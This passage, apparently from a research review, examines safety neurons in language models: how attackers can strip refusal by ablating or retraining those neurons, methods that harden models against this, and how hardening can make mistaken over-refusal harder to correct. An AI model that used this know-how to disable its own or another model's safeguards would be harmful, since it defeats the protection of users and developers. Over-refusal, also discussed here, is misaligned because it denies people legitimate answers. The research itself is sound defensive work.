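With p = 0.1, this is 65% for ten neurons and 88% for twenty, so spreading safety over more neurons would make the model more vulnerable to attack. The experiments are much better evidence than the proof, which gets its improvement by assuming that an attacker cannot reach the neurons switched off in training, although they are active again in the finished model.

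*Mask2Shield* (2026) also trains models to refuse with their safety neurons switched off, but adds training to preserve ordinary answers. The paper tested ten model configurations on 313 harmful prompts, identifying the safety neurons again in each model after training. The number of successful attacks per configuration fell from 80–279 to 1–44.

### Safety that is easy to repair or hard to remove

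Spreading safety over more neurons protects a model only if their combined contribution exceeds what refusal requires. Suppose a model refuses when its safety neurons contribute a total of at least 1. If ten neurons contribute 0.1 each, the model stops refusing if it loses any one of them. If they contribute 0.3 each, the total is 3, and the model still refuses after losing six.

The surplus can also cause over-refusal. Suppose a harmless question that sounds dangerous activates these neurons at 40% of full strength. If each neuron contributes 0.1 at full strength, the total is 0.4 and the model answers, but if each contributes 0.3, the total is 1.2 and the model refuses. Training can avoid this only by making the neurons better at distinguishing such questions from harmful ones.

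Training that makes safety harder to remove may also make it harder to correct. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers ablated safety neurons, models trained for robustness kept more of their safety but lost more accuracy on ordinary tasks. This loss could deter an attacker, who would be left with a less useful model, but a developer trying to stop a mistaken kind of refusal would face it too.

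Which property matters more depends on who has the weights. *NeST* assumes that a company hosts the model and that attackers can only send prompts. In that setting, a small set of neurons is easy to inspect and takes little compute to retrain, and outsiders cannot access it. Gao, Quan and colleagues assume that attackers can change the weights, as anyone can with an open model. A developer who releases weights could keep a private, unhardened copy, repair it when a problem appears, and then harden the repaired model. That would make repair easier for later releases but would not fix copies people had already downloaded.

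Training only a few parameters does not necessarily concentrate safety in them. A model trained with NeST may still rely on attention heads and many other neurons to refuse. The NeST experiments did not test whether the training made refusal easier to remove, and the NeuronGuard experiments did not test whether a hardened model is harder to repair. Researchers could measure the trade-off by training the same model with each method, then comparing how well each version resists attacks and how much retraining it takes to correct one mistaken type of refusal.
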